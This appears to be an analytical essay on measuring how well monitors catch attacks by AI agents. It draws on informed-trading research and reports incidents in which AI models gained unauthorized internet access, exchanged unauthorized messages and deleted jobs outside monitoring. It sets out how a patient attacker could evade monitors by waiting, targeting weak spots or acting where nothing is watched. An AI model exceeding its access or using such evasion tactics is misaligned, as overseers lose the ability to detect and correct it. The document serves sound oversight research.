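The most important assumption is that the queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. The method extrapolates only to more attacks of the kinds that the testers staged. An attacker who searches among a million such attacks might find the 44% case, but the forecast does not cover an attacker who invents another kind. Jones and colleagues did not study adversaries who adapt to the model. They also tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so going from 1,000 attacks to a million is at the limit of what they tried.

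The attacker also has to recognize the best opportunity. Someone misusing a chatbot can often keep trying until a request works, so even a small chance of success per attempt can add up to near-certainty. But an attacker who faces a monitor may lose its account or its deployment the first time it is detected. If one of the million attacks is likely to get past the monitor, that helps the attacker little unless it can tell which one.

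Jones and colleagues propose repeating the forecast during deployment, using the queries that actually arrive. This would reduce the mismatch between test and deployment and let the developer check whether the highest probabilities are rising as predicted.

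## Read the deployment record

Once agents are deployed, the operator also has a record of what the monitor flagged and what went wrong. If that record contains no attacks, how much it should reassure the operator depends on what an attacker would have done in the same period.

### What a quiet record shows

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that its agents include a patient attacker. In a given month this attacker would act with probability 0.2, and the monitor would catch it 30% of the time. A month passes without a confirmed attack. Honest agents always produce a month like that, if reviewers dismiss the false alarms. The attacker produces one with probability

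1 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.94

so the chance that the attacker is there is now

0.10 × 0.94 / (0.10 × 0.94 + 0.90) = 0.094 / 0.994 = 9.5%.

The operator has learned almost nothing. But the same lack of catches nearly rules out an attacker who made 50 indiscriminate attempts, because at a catch rate of 85.5%, the chance that all 50 went uncaught is less than 1 in 10^36.

| Attacker, believed 10% likely beforehand | Chance of a quiet month | Belief after a quiet month |
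| --- | --- | --- |
| Waits for higher stakes and never acts on routine work | 100% | 10% |
| Acts with probability 0.2, caught 30% of the time | 94% | 9.5% |
| Acts with probability 0.2, caught every time | 80% | 8.2% |
| Makes one attempt, caught 30% of the time | 70% | 7.2% |
| Makes five attempts, each caught 30% of the time | 17% | 1.8% |
| Makes 50 attempts, each caught 85.5% of the time | About 0% | About 0% |

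Even a perfect monitor would lower the probability of the patient attacker only to 8.2%, because this attacker does not act in most months. A better monitor mainly helps to rule out past attacks. After the quiet month, there is a 1.4% chance that this attacker acted without being caught, which a perfect monitor would reduce to zero.

The belief falls to 5% after 12 quiet months and to 1% after 39, provided that the agent, the monitor and the attacker's habits all stay the same. A company that replaces its agents every few months will never collect 39 comparable months. If the attacker is waiting for an important occasion, no number of routine months should lower the belief, which is Axelrod's point about track records.

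Silence can even make a patient attacker look slightly more likely. Suppose the operator starts by assigning a 10% probability to a patient attacker, 10% to an indiscriminate one and 80% to neither. A quiet month rules out the indiscriminate attacker and raises the probability of a patient one to 10.5%.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of trajectories, and that no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because of deliberate red-teaming, which shows that the monitor was working. The absence of highest-severity alerts limits how many attempts there could plausibly have been, regardless of the number of trajectories. If the monitor catches 30% of attempts, nine would all escape only 4% of the time, so the record is good evidence against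 nine or more. Three would all escape 34% of the time, so it is much weaker evidence against three.

These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which is wrong if they all happened somewhere the monitor doesn't cover. If there is a 5% chance that this was true of all 50 indiscriminate attempts, the probability assigned to that attacker falls only to about 0.6%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap of this kind, in which sub-agents ran outside the company's monitoring and one deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the deletion themselves rather than through an alert. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record to check.

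### When the absence of trades is informative

Dealers can learn more from a quiet period than this operator can. Easley and O'Hara (1992), in *Time and the Process of Security Price Adjustment*, showed that the time between trades affects the spread. Informed traders trade only when there is news that others lack, so a lull suggests there is no such news, and the dealer can quote a narrower spread.

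As an invented example, suppose that a trade occurs in 30% of one-minute intervals when there is no private news and in 50% when there is. Each minute without a trade multiplies the odds of news by 0.5/0.7. A dealer who starts with even odds would put the chance of news at about 3% after ten silent minutes. An operator who starts with even odds on the patient attacker would still put its chance at 35% after ten silent months.

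The dealer does better than the operator for two reasons. The dealer sees every trade, so it knows when there were none, whereas an operator who sees no attacks may have missed some. Also, informed traders in the model arrive at a known rate when there is news, whereas an attacker who can wait does not act at a known rate.

A similar inference about agents would therefore need two numbers, the catch rate on the attempts this attacker would choose and the chance that it would have acted by now. Staged attacks and random audits help estimate the catch rate, but the chance of acting is harder to estimate. A company could train a test agent to have a hidden harmful aim, give it ordinary work and count how often it acts, but that would measure the behavior of an attacker the company had made itself.

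A quiet period is more informative when an attacker would have had less reason to wait. If an agent knows that its developer will replace it at the end of the month, it might attack with probability 0.9 instead of 0.2. A quiet month would then lower the belief from 10% to 7.5%. That is a much bigger drop than in an ordinary month, but still a modest one because the monitor catches only 30% of attacks.

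### Inferring informed trading from order flow

Silence is weak evidence, but an attacker's activity may leave indirect signs in the traffic. Economists usually can't tell which traders are informed, so they have looked for similar signs of informed trading for decades.

One of their most popular measures is the probability of informed trading, or PIN, which Easley, Kiefer, O'Hara and Paperman introduced in 1996. It relies on imbalances between buys and sells. Uninformed buyers and sellers each arrive at an average rate of *ε* a day. On a share *α* of days there is private news, and informed traders also arrive at a rate of *μ*, buying if the news is good and selling if it is bad. A day without private news therefore has about *ε* buys and *ε* sells, and a day with good news has about *ε* + *μ* buys and *ε* sells.

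The researcher counts the buys and sells on each day, usually for at least a month. Let Pois(*k*; *r*) be the Poisson probability of *k* arrivals when the average is *r*, and let *δ* be the share of news days on which the news is bad. The probability of a day with *B* buys and *S* sells is

(1 − *α*) Pois(*B*; *ε*) Pois(*S*; *ε*)
+ *α*(1 − *δ*) Pois(*B*; *ε* + *μ*) Pois(*S*; *ε*)
+ *αδ* Pois(*B*; *ε*) Pois(*S*; *ε* + *μ*)

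Multiplying this over all the days gives the likelihood of the whole record, and the researcher picks the values of *α*, *δ*, *μ* and *ε* that make it largest. Then

PIN = *αμ* / (*αμ* + 2*ε*)

which is the expected number of informed trades divided by the expected number of all trades. With 40 uninformed buys and 40 uninformed sells a day, and 30 informed trades on one day in five, PIN is 6/86, or 7%.

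The method doesn't require identifying who traded, but it assumes that informed traders act whenever there is news, however busy the market is. In this example, their 30 trades create an imbalance equal to 27% of that day's trading. If they waited for a day with 80 uninformed buys and 80 uninformed sells, the same 30 trades would create an imbalance of only 16%.

### Activists who had to disclose their trades

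Testing such measures requires trades known to be informed, and a US disclosure rule provides them. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a company's shares and wants to influence its management must file Schedule 13D within ten days. The form lists every trade the investor made in the company's shares during the previous 60 days. For *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?*, Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2012) collected 1,725 of these filings from 2001 to 2010.

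The investors, usually called activists, knew their own plans, which was valuable information the market did not have. Share prices rose by about 6% more than the market from ten days before the filing to one day after it. The average activist held a stake of about $30 million and gained $1.13 million. Activists traded on about 15 of the 60 days and accounted for around a quarter of the trading on those days. Their trading should therefore show up in order flow if any informed trading does.

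Collin-Dufresne and Fos computed the standard measures for these shares, including Kyle's *λ*, which is the price movement per unit of net buying, and Amihud's illiquidity measure, which is the size of the day's price change divided by the dollar value of the shares traded. Economists usually read a high value of either as a sign that dealers face a lot of informed trading. Both were lower on the days when activists traded.

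| Measure | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kyle's *λ* | Days with and without activist trades | Almost 30% lower |
| Amihud illiquidity | Days with and without activist trades | Over 45% lower |
| PIN | The 60 days against the same period a year earlier | Over 10% lower |
| Return above the market | Days with and without activist trades | 0.62% against −0.04% |

The drops are smaller in regressions. Amihud's measure falls by a little over 25% once the regression allows for lasting differences between the companies, and another measure of price impact falls by 19%. But the measures designed to detect informed trading still moved in the wrong direction, indicating less of it while the activists' buying was pushing prices up (last row).

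Amihud's measure shows how this can happen. If a share moves by 1% on $1 million of trading one day and by 1.5% on $3 million the next, the price moves further on the second day but the measure halves.

For example, in the spring of 2012 the investor Carl Icahn's fund bought almost 7.5% of the gas producer Chesapeake Energy within 60 days, trading on 18 of them. Amihud's measure was 38% lower on those 18 days than on the others. When the fund disclosed its stake and its plan to replace the board, the shares rose about 5% in two trading days.

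### Why the measures failed

One explanation is that activists chose to trade on days when other people were trading heavily, which gave them more cover, as Kyle's model would predict. The measures pick up the heavy ordinary trading but miss the activists' trades.

Informed buying may also attract other traders, who make the market look more liquid, as an earlier study of illegal insider trading in a 1982 takeover suggested. Collin-Dufresne and Fos reply that activists were also more likely to trade when volume was high across the whole market and when the market as a whole was falling. One investor's purchases are unlikely to cause either condition. This doesn't rule out the other mechanism, but it shows that activists were at least partly choosing when to trade.

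The published version of *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) adds a second explanation, the type of order. In standard models, informed traders are in a hurry and accept whatever price the dealer quotes. Activists often placed limit orders instead, naming a price and waiting for someone to accept it. Fos explains in a summary of the research that they then received the bid-ask spread rather than paying it, especially before they reached the 5% threshold. A measure designed to detect impatient buyers therefore doesn't distinguish a patient informed buyer from a dealer.

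An attacker has the same two choices. Suppose an operator tracks the rate of unusual-looking file transfers, which is normally 10 per 1,000 on slow days and 6 per 1,000 on busy days. An attacker who adds three thefts to a busy day with 3,000 transfers raises that day's count from 18 to 21, or 7 per 1,000. An operator who compared that day with a slow one would conclude that the day of the thefts was safer. Comparing busy days only with other busy days would remove that error, but the three thefts would still be hard to spot among 18 harmless transfers that also look unusual.

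Collin-Dufresne and Fos suggest that the measures may work better for short-lived information, because a trader who must act before an announcement has less choice about when to trade. Their own data give mixed evidence. After crossing the 5% threshold, an activist has at most ten days before the filing is due and buys more aggressively, yet most of the measures were still lower on the days when activists traded. Ten days apparently leaves plenty of choice about when to buy. If the suggestion holds for monitors, traffic statistics would be most useful against attackers with only hours to act, such as someone using a stolen account that will soon be locked.

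Back, Crotty and Li (2017), in *Identifying Information Asymmetry in Securities Markets*, give a more basic reason to distrust order flow. If dealers know that insiders have far more private information about one company than about another, they will make the first company's shares more expensive to trade, and its insiders will trade less than they otherwise would. The two companies could then have the same pattern of buying and selling, in which case no statistic based on orders alone could show which one has more private information.

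Similarly, a deployment with many would-be attackers and a strict monitor can have the same rate of suspicious actions as one with few would-be attackers and a lax monitor. An operator who compares the two rates without accounting for how strict each monitor is will learn little about who is trying to attack.

Back and colleagues also collect evidence against PIN from other settings. PIN falls before merger announcements, when insiders have the most to gain, and it is higher for US Treasury bills than for individual shares, although hardly anyone has inside information about Treasury bills.

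### Measures built with known cases

Back and colleagues propose a model that uses price changes as well as orders, and they tried it on the activists' trades. It identified 70% of the days on which activists traded as days with private information. It also identified just under two thirds of the days on which they did not. The difference is statistically significant and in the right direction, which is more than the older measures achieved. As a detector, however, it would be nearly useless. If activists trade on a third of days, a positive result raises the chance that one is trading today from 33% to about 35%. (Some of the apparent false alarms may be real, since other informed traders could have been active on those days.)

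The signal was stronger closer to the filing. The gap between activists' trading days and other days was 9.2 percentage points in the last 30 days before the filing and 5.3 points in the 30 days before that. This somewhat supports the idea that hurried traders are easier to detect.

A more direct approach is to learn from known cases. In *Informed Trading Intensity*, Bogousslavsky, Fos and Muravyev (2024) trained a machine-learning method on one class of informed trades. Their measure rises before earnings reports, mergers and other news, so it seems to detect more than the particular trades it was trained on. The researchers attribute its success to capturing nonlinear relationships and interactions between informed trading, volume and volatility. A formula that always treats heavy trading as a good sign can't capture these.

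This is a real improvement, but it solves only part of the problem. The method needs a large set of trades identified as informed. A law produced that set in the activists' case, but no law makes attackers list their attempts. A measure trained on past cases also works best on similar cases, and informed traders who learned how it worked could change their habits. An operator with a few dozen confirmed incidents could use them to train a detector of unusual traffic, but should test it, like any other monitor, on kinds of incident left out of the training.

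### Compare actions with later outcomes

The activist study could show that the measures were wrong because it had the activists' own disclosures and the prices that followed, both of which the measures lacked. An operator can look for equivalents of both.

Dealers routinely compare their trades with later prices. Suppose a dealer sells a share at $10.05 when the midpoint between its bid and ask is $10.00, and five minutes later the midpoint is $10.03. Of the 5 cents the dealer charged above the midpoint, it has kept 2 and lost 3 to the price rise. A customer whose purchases are regularly followed by price rises probably knows something the dealer doesn't.

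The interval matters a great deal in this comparison. The five-minute version was among the measures that fell on days when activists traded, but five minutes was far too soon for prices to reflect what the activists knew. When Collin-Dufresne and Fos compared the same purchases with prices in the week after the filing, they found that the average activist had gained about $600,000 on them.

For agents, the later price corresponds to what eventually happened to the work. The operator can record whether someone reverted a change, a job failed, a repeated experiment gave the same result, or private data turned up elsewhere. It then compares agents and kinds of work by how often their passed actions had bad outcomes.

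In the earlier example of a million actions, selective attackers make 1,000 attempts, all in the weak group. In that group, the monitor passes 700 attacks and 98,010 harmless actions. If 0.5% of the harmless actions and half of the attacks later lead to a visible problem, the operator sees about 490 problems from harmless work and 350 from attacks. The problem rate is then 0.85% instead of 0.5%. Chance would typically move the 490 by about 22 in either direction, so the excess is clearly visible even though the monitor passed all of these actions.

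With only 100 attempts, the excess would be 35, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Work in the weak group may be more error-prone than other work, so the operator should compare it with the same kind of work done by people or by agents it has already investigated thoroughly. The comparison will also miss attacks whose harm never becomes visible. An operator worried about subtle sabotage of research would have to check for harm directly, for instance by repeating a random sample of experiments from scratch.

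### Test the monitor on real incidents

The equivalent of the activists' disclosures is a list of incidents that people discovered without the monitor's help. Each one shows whether the monitor flags a case that nobody staged.

Anthropic published such a test in September 2026. It concerns four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. None of the monitors below was running at the time, so Anthropic could later apply them to the transcripts of the first three incidents.

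| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline monitor for sabotage and reckless actions | Probably missed, about 1% of actions flagged | Flagged | Flagged, about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Auto mode, which can deny an agent's proposed action | 66% of actions denied | 7% denied | 55% denied |
| Classifiers against misuse for hacking | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |

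The offline monitor, the one meant for this kind of behavior, would have flagged two of the three incidents. The 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 9% to 99%, so we can conclude very little about that rate. But the third incident shows that the monitor can miss a serious real case almost entirely, and Anthropic ranks that incident as the most worrying of those it assessed in depth.

The percentages in the table are shares of actions or turns, and their practical meaning depends on what happens after a flag. The misuse classifiers end a session after one flagged turn. Auto mode only denies the action, and the agent can then try something else, so Anthropic doesn't assume that a 7% denial rate prevented the harm.

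The misuse classifiers did best, but they would have reacted to the exercise before anything went wrong. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They would presumably flag a harmless run of the same exercise too. Anthropic doesn't use them or auto mode in cybersecurity evaluations, because they flag so much.

Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch these behaviors, but this is weaker evidence because its engineers recently built those monitors to detect escapes of this kind. A fair test either runs the monitor as it stood before anyone knew about the incident, or runs the finished monitor on incidents discovered later.

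Hindsight is still useful for searching old records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company improved a monitor using what it learned from an incident that July, then used it to review past training and evaluation runs. The review found that severe forms of unauthorized communication between agents had become more common over one training run. This finding is evidence about how often the behavior occurred, but it doesn't show that the earlier monitor would have caught it.

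The models in these incidents were pursuing the tasks they had been given and weren't informed attackers. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight or hide evidence. An attacker that chose when to act should be harder to catch.

### How incidents come to light

Incidents found by other means are also a selected sample, because which ones make the list depends on what drew attention to them.

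At OpenAI, agents left their first unauthorized message for one another on May 12. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but when the agents took down an internal service on July 4, the people who handled the outage didn't know what the activity meant. On July 19, 68 days after the first message, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led to the investigation that uncovered the rest. The discovery might have taken longer if the agents had been less disruptive.

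OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's investigation, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan missed a further set of transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. They included the fourth incident, from January.

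Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four again is a useful check, but because the first pass selected for internet access, the search provides little evidence about sabotage that an agent could carry out entirely within the company's own systems.

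Employees can report only what they notice. OpenAI says its coding monitor flagged every interaction that staff had separately reported, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is a good result, but interactions that alarm a busy programmer are probably also easy for a monitor to detect.

The effect can be large. Suppose there are 100 attacks, 60 conspicuous and 40 subtle. The monitor catches 90% of the conspicuous ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 62% overall. Independently of the monitor, people discover half of the conspicuous attacks but only 5% of the subtle ones, so their list contains 30 conspicuous attacks and two subtle ones. On average, the monitor flags 27.4 of those 32, so its catch rate measured from the list is about 86%.

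The error can also go in the opposite direction. If a monitor stops the attacks it catches before they do any damage, nobody will discover those attacks any other way. The list then contains only attacks the monitor missed, and the apparent catch rate is zero. Guyton and colleagues' list of offshore account holders had a milder form of this bias.

An operator can reduce both errors by recording how each incident was discovered and calculating a separate catch rate for each route of discovery. Incidents discovered through visible damage or complaints probably give too high a figure. Those from random audits or a thorough review of old transcripts are closer to a fair sample. If the monitor blocks actions, the operator should also count the blocked attacks that would otherwise have been discovered by the same route. That requires judging what would have happened without the block, so it is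 easier to use incidents from places where the monitor wasn't running, as Anthropic did.

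## Report the result and judge a published one

An evaluator who has staged attacks, audited traffic and reviewed real incidents will have several catch rates for the same monitor. A useful report gives more than one, states the attacker assumed for each, and includes the figures a reader needs to convert a rate into a number of missed attacks.

### A completed report

Suppose a company wants to forecast how the monitor in the three-group example will do next month. It expects its agents to take 1,250,000 actions and the monitor to read 1,000,000 of them. The report starts with the monitoring and the tests.

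| Item | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Share of actions monitored | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 1%, or about 10,000 harmless actions flagged |
| Base rate among monitored actions | At most 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence for the base rate | 3,000 random audits of monitored actions, flagged or not, which found no attempts |
| Staged attacks | 300, with 100 in each group |

It then gives the catch rate for three attackers, with the staged attacks weighted to match what each attacker would do. The second and third attackers have a cutoff of 67%, because they would lose half as much from being detected as they would gain from succeeding.

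| Assumed attacker | Catch rate | 95% interval | Upper bound on missed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the odds and acts on every opportunity | 85.5% | 82% to 89% | 145 |
| Recognizes 80% of weak opportunities, mistakes 10% of others for weak | 62.6% | 58% to 67% | 374 |
| Knows the weak group and acts only there | 30% | 21% to 39% | 700 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a million actions include 1,000 attempts, so each bound is 1,000 times the miss rate. These bounds are upper limits, and the true number of missed attacks could be zero. The bounds could also be too low. If the catch rate in the weak group is 21%, the bottom of its interval, the last bound rises to 790. If the auditors would have recognized only half of the attacks they reviewed, the limit on the base rate and all three bounds double.

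The company should say which attacker it considers most likely and why. If it has no evidence either way, I expect a careful reader to plan around the 30%, so the summary should include it. Planning around 85.5% may lead the company to give its agents access that the monitor can't safely cover. That is usually a worse mistake than restricting them more than necessary, which may happen if the company plans around 30%.

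After the month ends, the company can replace each bound with an estimate based on the number of attempts reviewers confirmed among the flags.

These results don't cover the 250,000 actions that the monitor doesn't read. The monitor catches no attacks there, and the audits didn't sample those actions. Applying the same 0.1% limit to them would add at most 250 missed attacks, but that limit may not hold, because an attacker who can tell where the monitor isn't running might act only there. Auditing another 3,000 actions, drawn from the unmonitored ones, would give the company a limit for that part too.

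### Follow an attack to the person who can stop it

A flag prevents no harm until someone acts on it. An offline monitor is useful only if it reads the transcript and flags it, the flag passes any later filters and reaches a person, and that person escalates it soon enough to matter. Here are the results for 1,000 attempts, using an invented rate for each step and assuming the attacker acts on every opportunity.

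| Step | Share that get through the step | Attempts remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor reads the activity | 80% | 800 |
| The monitor flags it | 85.5% | 684 |
| The flag reaches a reviewer | 90% | 616 |
| The reviewer escalates it | 80% | 492 |
| The escalation comes in time to limit the harm | 75% | 369 |

The monitor's catch rate is 85.5%, but the company responds in time to only 37% of attempts. With a catch rate of 30% and the other rates unchanged, it responds in time to 13%.

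Multiplying the rates is correct if testers measured each one on the attempts that got through the previous step. If they measured the steps separately, the result can be far off, because the same attacks often get past several steps. Suppose half of all attempts are conspicuous and the rest are subtle. The monitor flags 95% of the conspicuous attempts and 25% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. Reviewers, tested separately on the same mix, also recognize 95% of the conspicuous attempts and 25% of the subtle ones.

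Multiplying the averages gives an estimate that 36% of attempts are both flagged and escalated. The true figure is 48%, because most attempts that reach the reviewers are conspicuous, and the reviewers are good at recognizing conspicuous attacks.

Multiplying the miss rates is too optimistic when the second check is a backup. Suppose a second monitor, with the same rates as the first, reads everything independently, and either monitor can raise the alarm. Each misses 40% of attempts. Because both miss mostly subtle attacks, 28% of attempts get past both, rather than the 16% found by multiplying the miss rates.

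| Arrangement | Catch rate from multiplying averages | True catch rate | Catch rate on subtle attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor flags, then reviewer must escalate | 36% | 48% | 6% |
| Either of two monitors can raise the alarm | 84% | 72% | 44% |

An informed attacker would make only subtle attempts, so even the true average catch rate is far too high for that attacker. The best way to avoid these errors is to send each staged attack through the whole process, without telling the reviewers which transcripts are staged, and record how far each one gets, by group.

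Coverage, the share of activity that is monitored, needs a separate measurement, because testers who hand transcripts directly to the monitor don't check whether it would have received them. A company can multiply the end-to-end rate by coverage only if attackers can't tell which activity is monitored. If they can tell, and they have what they need in the unmonitored part, the end-to-end rate is zero.

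The median delay can also mislead, because it leaves out attacks that nobody escalated. If reviewers escalate 60 of 100 staged attacks, 30 of them within a day, the median delay among those 60 is about a day, even though reviewers escalated only 30% of all the attacks that quickly. Reporting the share of all staged attacks escalated within an hour, a day and a week is clearer.

Real delays can be much longer than any of these. The January incident in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) came to light only in August, so an average delay calculated in July would have left it out.

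### What developers disclose

GovAI found that the public can't judge how effective offline monitoring is overall at Anthropic or OpenAI from what the two companies publish. As far as GovAI knows, no other developer has published anything about its offline monitoring. Both companies test their monitors with staged attacks, but the rate Anthropic publishes covers only the second step in the table above.

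GovAI also gives little weight to the OpenAI monitor's perfect agreement with employees' own reports, because employees may notice only obvious misbehavior. More reports would not solve this problem. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had flagged all 20, we could be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of the kind of misbehavior employees report, but it could still miss every case of a kind they never notice.

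GovAI recommends that companies report four figures:

- the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the fraction of staged attacks that the monitoring process sends to a human reviewer
- the fraction of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

Its fifth recommendation is to make the staged attacks resemble those a real adversary would make, since the second and third figures are informative only if they do.

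These recommendations would fix most of the problems with the chain. The second and third figures can be multiplied safely because the third counts only attacks that reached a reviewer. But none of the five recommendations includes the false-alarm rate, and the last one is harder to satisfy than it looks. Even if every staged attack closely resembled a real one, the mix of attacks could be wrong. For example, a third of the staged attacks might come from each group while the attacker used only the weak group. Companies should therefore also publish a rate for each group, or at least for each of several stated attackers.

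The few published coverage figures show why the denominator matters. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from their internal agents, which became METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to BestHub's summary of that assessment, *Can AI Go Rogue?*, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its agent traffic evaded its automated monitors, and Anthropic's monitoring caught over 80% of attacks in artificial scenarios.

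Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that in October METR examined OpenAI's internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a more powerful model. METR estimated that between 75% and 94% of their traffic was eligible for monitoring, which would leave between 6% and 25% unmonitored. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the first figure, because the two come from different months and traffic that was never eligible for monitoring may not count as having evaded it. But a reader who saw only the first figure would have thought that coverage was nearly complete.

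Coverage can also lapse without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which led it to revise an earlier rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A report should therefore give the dates each coverage figure applies to and explain how the company checked it.

### What the catch rate contributes to a claim of low risk

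Developers usually present monitoring results as part of a larger argument. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic makes eight claims about the risk from misaligned models. Some are about the models themselves, for example that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are about mitigation, for example that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is likely to be prevented or limited. The mitigation claims depend on monitoring. An appendix describes the offline monitors, their evaluations and their limitations. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

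Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

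A poor monitor can be acceptable if the agent's capability is limited. An agent that can't tell where the monitor is weak, or can't carry out a subtle attack, is close to the 85.5% row of the completed report. A more capable agent could move toward the 30% row even with the same monitor, so a catch rate may stop being useful when the model changes. A company whose safety case depends on limited capability should re-estimate the attacker's knowledge for each new model.

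### How much to publish

The main argument for secrecy is that a published report could help attackers, as the same three rows show. If the report describes the weak group well enough for the attacker in the second row to cut its mistakes from 10% to 1%, the catch rate falls from 62.6% to 36.2%. Those who benefit could include an AI agent that finds the report online or in its training data.

METR accepts part of this argument. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) says that transparency sometimes trades off against security and that developers needn't share everything about their models. A METR transparency proposal, described in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, adds that disclosure could leak competitive information and could give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks they would have to report.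 A monitoring team that must publish its worst result might stage fewer difficult attacks.

But a company doesn't have to keep the whole report secret to hide a weak spot. It can publish the share of activity monitored, the false-alarm rate, the share of staged attacks that reach a reviewer and the delays without revealing which actions the monitor handles badly. It can also publish catch rates for groups A, B and C without saying which actions belong to C. Once it has fixed a weakness and checked the fix with new attacks, it can usually describe the old weakness too.

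Even an unlabeled 30% shows attackers that a weak group exists and is worth looking for. A company would also prefer to keep that figure quiet to protect its reputation. If it does, readers can't tell which reason was decisive. Like the buyers in Akerlof's car market, they have grounds to suspect that the results a company withholds are worse than those it publishes.

An outside assessor can reduce that suspicion by examining the withheld material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided an unredacted version of the report, and the review covers the redactions as well as the argument. In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could learn of this conclusion without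 learning how to exploit the weaknesses.

The value of such a review depends on its terms. Jurkovic and colleagues describe theirs as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any of it or vetoed publication, but did neither. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on a different subject, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers, so protection against attackers isn't the only motive for redaction.

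Assessors' access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

Gyges (2026) doubts that this is enough, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, and that METR isn't really independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. The staffing problem may become less serious, since METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but more money doesn't fix the other two. An assessor who can lose access at the company's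 discretion has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody censors a report.

One response is to let outsiders check the assessor. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible along with their verdicts. Outside scientists could then form their own views, competing companies could try each other's methods, and everyone could see which assessors do careful work. Cotra concedes that some redaction is unavoidable and that METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident left out its prompts and code.

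I think the most useful compromise is for the company to publish the completed report with unlabeled groups and let an assessor see the labels. The assessor would also choose some of the staged attacks and publish its own catch rate for an informed attacker. A verdict that monitoring is "adequate" would be much less informative, because readers couldn't compare it with a different estimate or with next year's result.

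### Questions to ask about a published catch rate

Suppose a company announces that its monitor catches 92% of attacks and gives no further details. A reader can at least calculate how bad the weakest group might be. If the overall miss rate in the test is *M* and one kind of attack makes up a share *s* of the staged attacks, the monitor's measured catch rate on that kind could be as low as

1 − *M*/*s*

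or zero if the result is negative. With a miss rate of 8%, a kind that makes up a tenth of the test could have a catch rate of only 20%, and a kind that makes up 8% or less could have escaped every time. To find out whether something like this has happened, the reader needs answers to the following questions.

- **What were the attacks?** The company should give the number of staged attacks of each kind and the catch rate for each. If many are variations on a few ideas, the true uncertainty is larger than the number of attacks suggests.
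- **Which attacker does the figure describe?** An average over all staged attacks describes an attacker who happens to make the same choices as the testers. Look for a second figure that assumes the attacker knows something about the monitor.
- **How many harmless actions does the monitor flag at the same threshold?** The answer should come from the company's own traffic, since false-alarm rates can differ several-fold between sets of harmless work.
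- **How much activity does the monitor read?** Ask also whether an agent could tell which activity goes unread.
- **What does "catch" mean?** It could mean that the monitor raised a flag, that a person read it, or that someone stopped the attack in time.
- **Had the developers already seen these attacks?** A monitor that they tuned on the same kinds will usually do worse on new ones. If they tried several monitors and reported the best, they should have retested it.
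- **Who looked for attacks that the monitor passed?** Without random audits or some other search, "no incidents" may only mean that nobody found any.
- **Which agent, which monitor and which dates?** A new model may know more about the monitor than the old one did, and a new monitor may have different weak spots.
- **Who outside the company has seen the evidence it withheld?** The answer is more reassuring if the company couldn't have stopped them from publishing a worse figure.
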